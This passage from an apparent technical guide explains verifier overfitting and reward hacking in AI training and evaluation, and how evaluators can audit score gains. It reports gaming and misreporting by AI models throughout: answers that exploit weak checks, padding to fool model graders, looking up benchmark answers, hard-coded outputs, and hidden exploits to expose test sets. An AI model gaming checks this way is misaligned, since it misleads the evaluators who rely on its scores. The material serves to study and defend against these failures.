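If the search raises the score, the evaluator still has to find out whether the model got better at the task or only at passing the check. *Verifier overfitting* is a rise in the verifier's score without a matching rise in the intended ability. It is called *reward hacking* when the answers exploit a flaw in the check. Neither term implies that the model intends to cheat.

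### Six ways a score can rise falsely

| Cause of the rise | Telltale sign |
|---|---|
| Answers exploit gaps in the tests | Accepted answers fail extra tests, or fail when names and values change |
| Answers persuade a model grader | Accepted answers share an odd style, and people reject them |
| The model finds the answer or the scorer | The log shows a visit to the benchmark's page or test files, or a right answer with no work behind it |
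| The model memorises the training tasks | The score falls sharply on new tasks of the same kind |
| The model learns the format | A more tolerant checker accepts the old answers too |
| The evaluator tunes prompts or checkpoints on the final tasks | The score falls on tasks that played no part in any choice |

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a gap in a check. They described eastbound and westbound trains to a model and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". GPT-5-mini sometimes just listed the eastbound trains by name. The checker accepted the list because it only tested whether an answer labelled these trains correctly, even though the list can't classify any other train.

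In RL experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its answers with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These strings caused the model grader to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this in later runs.

Agents with internet access may look up the answer. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across a benchmark's dataset in a web search, opened the page and found the answer there. In another log, DeepSeek V3 failed to render a file it needed to reproduce a paper's results and submitted a hard-coded value. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI agents that had left a cyber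 evaluation seemed to be trying to understand its scorer.

The most elaborate case of memorisation comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table instead of compiling programs. The study also illustrates the danger of reporting a score that was also used to choose the answer. In runs with the coding agent Codex, the search strategy that always kept the program that scored best on the visible tests had the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores.

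It is a less serious problem if the score rises because the model has learned the answer format. GEPA's boxed-answer prompt raised a DeepSeek model's score partly in this way. The original score had underestimated the model, so that part of the gain was not new ability.

### Why selection favours the verifier's errors

A verifier's score reflects both the quality of the answer and the verifier's error. Selecting the highest score therefore favours good answers and lucky errors alike. If quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed, and the score is X + Z, then an answer that scores t points above average is better than average by

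t × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If the scoring errors vary as much as the quality of the answers does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, false acceptances become a bigger problem as the search moves on to harder tasks. Right answers are rarer on these tasks, so they make up a smaller share of the accepted answers. A short search mostly finds answers to easy problems, while a longer one adds accepted answers to hard problems, and more of these are wrong.

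Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how often accepted answers to mathematics problems were false positives. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, and asked human experts to check a sample of the accepted ones. The experts judged 28% to be false positives for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. The last figure was only 24.4% with one model as the judge and 12.6% with another, so using either model instead of the experts would have hidden much of the problem.

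Training against a pass-or-fail verifier has a similar limit. At the ideal optimum with a KL penalty, all accepted answers to a problem keep their relative probabilities, so the share of them that are correct stays the same. If the model is correct 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, the true success rate can rise to about 34% while the verifier's score approaches 100%.

Real training can do worse because its updates don't necessarily reinforce all accepted answers equally. Moya and colleagues derive conditions under which the updates favour hacked answers over correct ones that earn the same reward.

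### The overoptimisation curves

The measured curves of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using best-of-n selection or RL, and tracked the gold model's scores for its outputs.

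The gold score first rose and then fell. To describe the curves, the researchers used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original:

R_bon(d) = d(A_bon − B_bon·d)

R_RL(d) = d(A_RL − B_RL·log d)

R is the gain in the gold score over the original model. A and B are constants fitted separately for each method, and they depend on the proxy's size and training data, among other things. (The paper calls them α and β, but this account uses those symbols for other quantities.) A larger B means the proxy becomes misleading sooner.

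For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Rank all possible answers by their proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let u be the rank of an answer. One random answer has a uniformly distributed rank, but the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. The table adds an invented gold score, with A = 1 and B = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

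| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score (invented constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B), which is 2 in this example and corresponds to about 147 answers. Sampling more answers than that makes the selected answer worse by the gold standard, even though its proxy score keeps rising. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1).

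Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. RL needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so divergence can't be used to compare how strongly the two methods have optimised against a verifier.

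A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the score at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. An evaluator who relies on a penalty to prevent overfitting therefore still needs a second measure of quality.

Independent noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because under the formula for X and Z above, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, though by less. Some other error must grow as the optimisation reaches unusual answers. The exact curves apply to learned reward models with continuous scores, and there is no reason to expect the same constants, or even the same shape, for unit tests.

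### Do false gains grow during training?

Recent studies disagree about this. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no growth when models trained on weak unit tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same 250 short programming tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105. Zhang trained each version for 400 steps with five random seeds, and wrote down the main predictions in advance.

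The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out tasks, the model trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.2 points ahead of the one trained on the weak tests, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was already at its long-run level in the first few steps. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught the model new exploits. Two other small model families gave similar results on the main measures, but wrongly rewarded programs could still become more common in larger models or longer runs.

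Zhang also checked all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. Only 47.6% were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults in the tests. Disagreement between two verifiers is therefore a reason to read the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model got it wrong.

SpecBench gives agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, while a hidden test uses both in one query. Zhao and colleagues found that agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. More search steps did not remove the gap and sometimes widened it.

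Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad, because an agent may write each feature honestly and still fail to make the features work together. Either way, the visible score is misleading as a measure of ability.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that false gains grew during training with a weak grader. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong model grading the answers against rubrics. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that three stronger judges all rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend.

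An outside medical benchmark confirmed that training on the weak grader's rewards eventually harmed the model. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader continued to improve. The two graders made the same types of mistake in similar proportions. They often accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, or gave credit for a claim the answer never stated. A stronger grader of the same kind may therefore reduce false gains without removing their causes.

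Models can also learn shortcuts from rule-based checks. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models on the train puzzles, each with a different checker supplying the reward. The first checker used the original names of the trains and cars, and the second renamed them before testing the answer. Renaming breaks an answer that only lists train names but doesn't affect a true rule, such as one about red cars. The gap between the two checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept growing when the first checker supplied the reward, but stayed near zero when the second did. Renaming is also an easy way to audit finished answers, since it needs no access to the model's weights.

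A scoring rule that is too lenient can even make a model worse. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could calculate exactly which facts determined each decision. This let them score every rollout correctly while training the model against a flawed verifier.

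One of these verifiers checked that the cited facts were enough to determine the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The flawed verifier gave a worse result than the exact one in all ten replications, and clearly worse in seven, but the size of the loss varied.

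Some flaws did not have this effect. Random errors weakened the training signal, but errors that still ranked better answers above worse ones did no harm. A verifier that rewarded only the right decision soon gave every answer full marks, so 137 of 150 steps produced no signal.

These results may differ depending on whether a single trick works on many tasks. The largest group of errors in Zhang's experiment was 55 different wrong programs, which gave the model no common trick to learn. Listing names works on every train puzzle, and citing more facts works for every access decision. An evaluator should therefore look for errors that share a feature, even if the overall error rate is low.

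A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation during training. Huang and colleagues found that model graders were more accurate than rule-based checkers in static tests, but easier to exploit during RL. They recommend graders that output only a judgement over those that write their reasoning first.

### The limits of resampling

Overfitting to a verifier can happen without training. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies drawing answers from a model until one passes an imperfect verifier. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they can't make the verifier more accurate.

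*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the exact formula for a single problem. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. If the user makes N independent attempts and picks an accepted answer at random, the probability of getting a right one is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

This cannot exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. The table shows the effect for a model that is right 1% of the time and a verifier that accepts every right answer.

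| Attempts | Verifier accepts no wrong answers | Verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

The same errors inflate pass@k. If the errors were random, a model with no ability would appear to solve 87% of problems within 100 attempts with this verifier. An evaluator who reports a high pass@k should therefore check the accepted answers, especially on problems where only one or two attempts passed.

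Stroebl and colleagues used short Python problems to test the limit, with the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge the results. Weaker models produced a higher share of false positives. Some produced so many that they could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of this effect came from problems with poor tests.

The researchers also gave each right answer a value of 1 and set a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each wrong answer the verifier accepted. With a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. For the weakest models with a high penalty, it was zero. This limit applies to someone who will use the answer, but an evaluator looking for a hidden ability can keep sampling, provided that somebody checks what the verifier accepts.

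Later work has shown that changing the verifier can move the limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* confirmed that verifiers accept a larger share of the wrong programs that stronger models write, even though fewer of those models' accepted answers are wrong. For verifiers that give a score, this pattern depended on the user's acceptance threshold. A user who picks the highest-scoring answer instead of any accepted one faces a different limit, which depends on how many of the very highest-scoring answers are right.

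Combining verifiers can help too. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined several weak verifiers, and the gap between producing a right answer and selecting it shrank by an average of 14.5%. But adding judges can make results worse. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote lowers the limit if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of science questions.

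### How cheating changed the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

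| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and the rollouts are the same. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate the model because it might have been able to do some of these tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the rollouts with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

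METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. An evaluator with access to the tasks can get better evidence by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. Closing the loopholes matters even more in an RL search, because rewarding the cheating runs would make cheating more common.

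### An audit after the run

The evaluator needs one verifier to monitor the training and another, which has had no influence on it, to judge the result. If only one extra verifier is available, human readers can take the other role. The audit then has five steps:

1. **Monitor the run.** At regular intervals, score the model on the selection tasks with the training verifier and the monitoring verifier. Stop if the training score keeps rising while the other does not, and go back to a version from before they diverged.
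2. **Use the reserved verifier.** Run the original model and the chosen version on the final tasks, with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts, and score both with the verifier that played no part in the search.
3. **Try new tasks.** Write some after the run, or change the names and numbers in old ones. Check that the changed tasks are still equally difficult.
4. **Read rollouts.** Mix those from before and after training so that the readers don't know which are which, and include the command logs.
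5. **Repair and repeat.** Count exploits as failures, close the loopholes and rerun the tasks they affected.

The readers should concentrate on rollouts where the verifiers disagree. In a simulation for *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), checking 40% of items at random lowered the error floor only from 0.25 to 0.22, because most of the checks went to items that the verifier already judged well. Using four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered it to 0.14, but required four calls per item. It is still worth checking a random sample of the answers that both verifiers accept, since both may have made the same mistake.

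Evaluators can also plant loopholes whose use is easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for command-line tasks. An evaluator might, for example, add a hidden file containing the solution and automatically flag any run that reads it. This reliably counts one kind of cheating, but a model that ignores the file may still exploit flaws that nobody planted.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a cheaper warning than running three judges at every interval. The researchers generated answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compared how likely the model was to give those answers with and without it. The difference shrank as training improved the model. In all four of their runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three judges' score peaked. The difference is a useful signal for when to stop training, but it can't show whether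 the rubric itself describes a good answer.

In an invented example, an evaluator trains a model to solve programming tasks and tests saved versions on 200 selection tasks, with one attempt at each. A monitoring verifier produces the audited score, and human readers settle the disagreements.

| Training step | Training verifier's score | Audited score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 18% |
| 100 | 32% | 29% |
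| 200 | 45% | 36% |
| 300 | 58% | 36% |
| 400 | 70% | 35% |

The training score rises by 50 points and the audited score by 17, so only about a third of the apparent gain is real. Before training, the verifier accepts 40 answers, of which 36 are right. At step 400 it accepts 140, of which 70 are right. Assuming it never rejects a right answer, its false-positive rate has risen from 2.4% (4 of 164 wrong answers) to 54% (70 of 130). Correcting the final score with the error rate from before training would give 69%, almost twice the audited 35%.

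If the two tests are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the audited gain runs from about 8.5 to 25.5 points, so some improvement is very likely. The drop from 36% to 35% is far too small to be meaningful. But the last 200 steps raised the training score by 25 points without any visible improvement in the audited score.

The evaluator should run the version from step 200 once on the final tasks, with the reserved verifier. Its 36% on the selection tasks may be slightly inflated, because the evaluator used that score in choosing the version. If readers find that many of the wrong programs print the expected output without calculating it, the evaluator should fix the flaw that lets these programs earn reward and restart training from a version that doesn't yet rely on it. The model may be able to score above 36%, because much of the reward in this run went to a trick instead of to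 correct programs.

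## Telling a hidden ability from a newly learned one

An audit can confirm that a gain is real without showing where it came from. RL may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one, and the trained model's score could be the same in both cases.

Whether an ability was hidden or newly learned matters to anyone estimating what the original model could do. If it was hidden, a user could bring it out with a better prompt or enough attempts. If the model learned it during RL, a user would have to train the model too. A developer who keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning service can therefore worry less about a learned ability than about a hidden one. The distinction also matters for sandbagging, since a model can't have withheld an ability it didn't have.

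### Crossing pass@k curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after RL, giving both versions many attempts at each problem. If RL teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original never solves, however many attempts it gets.

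For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each original model and its RL-trained version the same prompt and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL-trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The programming and visual tasks gave similar curves.

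The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows their GRPO run.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
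| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Average pass@k can rise at k = 1 and fall at k = 256 if RL helps on some problems and harms on others. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and RL raises that rate to 60% on the first problem but cuts it to 0.01% on the second. Average pass@1 then rises from 5% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 51%.

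The curves don't always cross. Of the six RL methods that Yue and colleagues tried, three matched or slightly beat the original model on the test problems at k = 256. All six were still ahead on the easier benchmark MATH500, although the original model already solved 96.2% of its problems.

The researchers also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, and the original solved all of those and four more. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original did not solve.

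Finally, they measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | problem and earlier tokens) )

Lower perplexity means a more likely answer. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities under the original model in the lower part of the range for the original model's answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes existing solutions more frequent but does not add new ones. They also tested a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This model outperformed its original model at every k, so pass@k can detect a wider range of abilities.

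Two problems are a very small sample. Perplexity can also stay low even when an answer contains a step that the original model would almost never take. In a 1,000-token answer where every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.111. If one of those tokens has a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.126, but the whole answer becomes 900,000 times less likely.

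### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses also raise the score more when k is large. A model that picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of at least one right answer at k = 16. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guesses would get about 64% of them right at k = 1,024. The original model could therefore catch up without being able to solve the problems.

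Yue and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that guessing explained the crossing curves. Guesswork is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests, yet the programming curves crossed too. When they removed the AIME problems that the model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning, the curves for the remaining 18 problems showed a similar trend. They also read the original model's reasoning on problems it solved less than 5% of the time. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case.

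Even careful readers miss errors. One of the two solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The final answer is still right because the errors cancel.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts a correct answer only if the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is also correct. For example, it excludes a solution that reaches the right answer, 480, after assuming that a rhombus is a square and putting the centre of the figure in the wrong place.

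The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. The original model caught up as before when measured by ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024 when measured by CoT-Pass@K. The 2025 result is more informative because the contest took place after the original model's training-data cutoff. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

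These results depend on the grader, a model with 8 billion parameters that judged each solution three times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgements on hard problems by hand and considered it fairly reliable, but they don't report its error rates. They argue that requiring all three judgements to be positive reduces a false-positive rate of f to f³. This holds only if the errors are independent, but a model that judges the same solution three times is likely to repeat its mistakes.

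False positives are unlikely to explain the trained model's lead, because they would mostly help the model that writes more flawed solutions. A bigger risk is that the grader was stricter with the original model. It was told to count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, and some of the original model's solutions are only a few lines long. If that model wrote a sound solution in 0.5% of attempts, 1,024 attempts would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If the grader rejected four in five of these solutions for being brief, the chance of it accepting at least one would fall to 64%. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that the original model lacked the solutions. A better test would be for people to grade a sample from both models without knowing which model wrote each solution.

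Wen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely even though it rewards only the final answer. The main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The improvement could still be elicitation, because GRPO reinforces sound solutions that the model already writes some of the time.

### When simple skills combine

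A model can fail a long task even though it can do every step. If it gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it completes them in 16.8%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RL can create new abilities by improving the steps until the whole task becomes feasible.

The researchers used four kinds of symbolic problem with unfamiliar notation to rule out memorised answers. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, so "FWD (ad)" means three steps forward. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with RL on 12,800 problems that had only one operation each, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

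Before training, a model failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of these problems at least 12.5% of the time, and its success rate on that group averaged about 60%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats this as a new capability, but 128 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. Even at the 0.24% rate in the example above, 1,024 attempts would have a 92% chance of including at least one success. The model may therefore have been able to solve some of these problems before training, but only rarely.

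The paper builds on 2025 studies by Yuan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, which also argue that RL can teach models to combine skills. Other experiments had less success:

- *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, found that models often scored above 69% on separate skills after RL but almost always failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.
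- *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models with RL on chains of three to five calculations. This helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, even though the models could already do the separate calculations.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that the reverse worked less well.

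Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of combination each task requires. Longer problems in the symbolic tasks repeat the same operation, so a model can solve them by getting better at each step. Problems in *OMEGA* require the model to combine two different methods, which it doesn't practise when it trains on each method alone.

Longer training has also given mixed results. Wen and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged RL that found new reasoning patterns but some loss in pass@k. They also cite AceReason-Nemotron's developers, who reported statistically significant gains for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems. Sun and colleagues' experiment with an invented programming language is harder to explain as elicitation, because the model never succeeded before training. In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, however, more training reduced the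 number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

### Accessible support

Part of this dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce every solution. If all of those solutions counted as existing abilities, training could never add anything. Li and Liu propose a more practical standard, *accessible support*, which is the set of behaviours a model can produce within a limited budget. Training that makes these behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that adds to the set is creation.

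| Behaviour | Original model | What it takes to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Succeeds under ordinary sampling | RL or demonstrations can make it more reliable |
| Rare | Succeeds occasionally in many attempts | RL can make it common, sometimes suddenly |
| Behind a barrier | Rarely gets through a series of unlikely steps | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Out of reach | Never produces it | New information, such as further data |

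An ability's category depends on the model, the sampling method, the verifier and the budget. A problem that the model solves in 0.24% of attempts will usually look out of reach with 128 attempts and rare with 1,024. A claim that RL created an ability is therefore incomplete unless it states the number of attempts. A sensible budget for estimating risk is the number of attempts that likely users could make and check.

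Li and Liu offer no experiments and no exact way to draw the boundaries. Evidence from inside the models doesn't show exactly where they lie either. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) examined attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. SFT brought many additional heads into use, while GRPO made fewer changes and seemed mainly to reuse existing pathways. This is consistent with GRPO eliciting a hidden ability, but a few small changes could also make a long chain of steps feasible for the first time.

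### Training on random rewards

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a model can't learn the right answers from them. But in 2025, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards could still raise a model's score. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the Qwen result with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers.

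One explanation is that the model saw the test problems during its original training (contamination). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that random and incorrect rewards activate memorised shortcuts.

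The prompt format probably contributed too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template sharply lowered the Qwen models' starting scores, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes Qwen-Math as highly sensitive to formatting, so some of the gain may be recovery from a bad prompt. Shao and colleagues suggested another cause, that GRPO's limit on changes to each token's probability favours whatever the model already tends to write. Later researchers calculated that this effect was too small to explain the gain.

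Memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main training and one from soon after the start of a further stage on selected data. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each.

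| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Since the answers and rewards were identical, the different gains must come from the models. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, a third saved version improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The random tokens contained no arithmetic to learn from, so this model must already have had much of the ability.

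As a control, an evaluator can repeat an RL run with the same tasks and settings but replace the verifier's score with a coin toss. If the control produces most of the gain, the verifier's judgements weren't necessary, and the gain probably comes from existing ability, memorised answers or a better format. One control run is not enough, because results vary widely between runs. In the second row of the table, the average gain was 4.5 points, but one run gained 66.5.

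The model may still have had a hidden ability even if the random-reward control shows no gain. Correct rewards can selectively reinforce a rare success, while random rewards reinforce right and wrong answers alike. Mao and colleagues found a stage late in the model's main training when correct rewards worked well but random ones did little.

### A test for hidden and learned abilities

An evaluator can combine these methods in five steps, using tasks that play no part in training:

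1. **Sample the original model first.** Use the best reasonable prompts and several temperatures, and draw as many answers as a determined user could check. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of their prompts to keep the comparison even, but an evaluator looking for hidden ability should try them.
2. **Repeat the sampling before training.** Count the problems that the original model solves only in the second batch. If it solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, there is a 25% chance that it will fail 128 times and then succeed at least once in the next 128.
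3. **Compare problem by problem after training.** Draw the same number of answers from the trained model and list the problems that each model solves. Check the reasoning behind rare successes with the same standard for both models.
4. **Calculate the original model's likelihood of the new solutions.** Look at individual tokens as well as the average. If one step is very unlikely, give the original model the solution up to and including that step, and see whether it can finish.
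5. **Run several random-reward controls.** Also test both models on newly written problems to detect memorised answers.

The likelihoods in the fourth step can also help estimate a success rate that is too low to measure by sampling. If p(y) is the original model's probability of an answer and q(y) is the trained model's, the original model's success rate is

Σ p(y) over right answers = E_q[ C(y) · p(y)/q(y) ]

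where C(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The evaluator samples from the trained model and averages the ratio, counting wrong answers as zero. This misses any right answers that the trained model no longer gives. For long answers, a few very large ratios can dominate the average, so it is only a rough guide and will often be too low.

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The original model solved the problem several times with sound reasoning | "The original model could already solve this in about x% of attempts. Training made it more reliable." |
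| It never succeeded in n attempts, but the new solution is about as likely as its own answers | "We found no success in n attempts. The original model might succeed with more." |
| It never succeeded in n attempts, and the new solution includes steps it almost never takes | "Training made this problem solvable. It was out of reach for the original model with our prompts and n attempts." |
| Random rewards produced most of the gain | "The gain did not depend on correct rewards. It may reflect existing ability, memory or format." |
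| The gain disappeared on newly written problems | "We found no evidence of a general ability. The model may have memorised answers." |

None of these results rules out that some prompt could have brought out the ability before training. The results may also differ between problems, so the evaluator should report how many problems fall into each row. If training made the model reliable on 40 problems, and the original model had solved 31 of them at least once in 1,000 attempts, only the other nine could be evidence of learning.

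## Comparing the result with supervised fine-tuning

An evaluator who has some worked answers can fine-tune the model on them instead of optimising against a verifier. Trying both shows whether optimising against the verifier finds anything that fine-tuning misses. It also helps keep the evaluator from concluding, after a failed RL run, that the model lacks an ability that one demonstration would have brought out.

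### How much information each signal carries

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward for it carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

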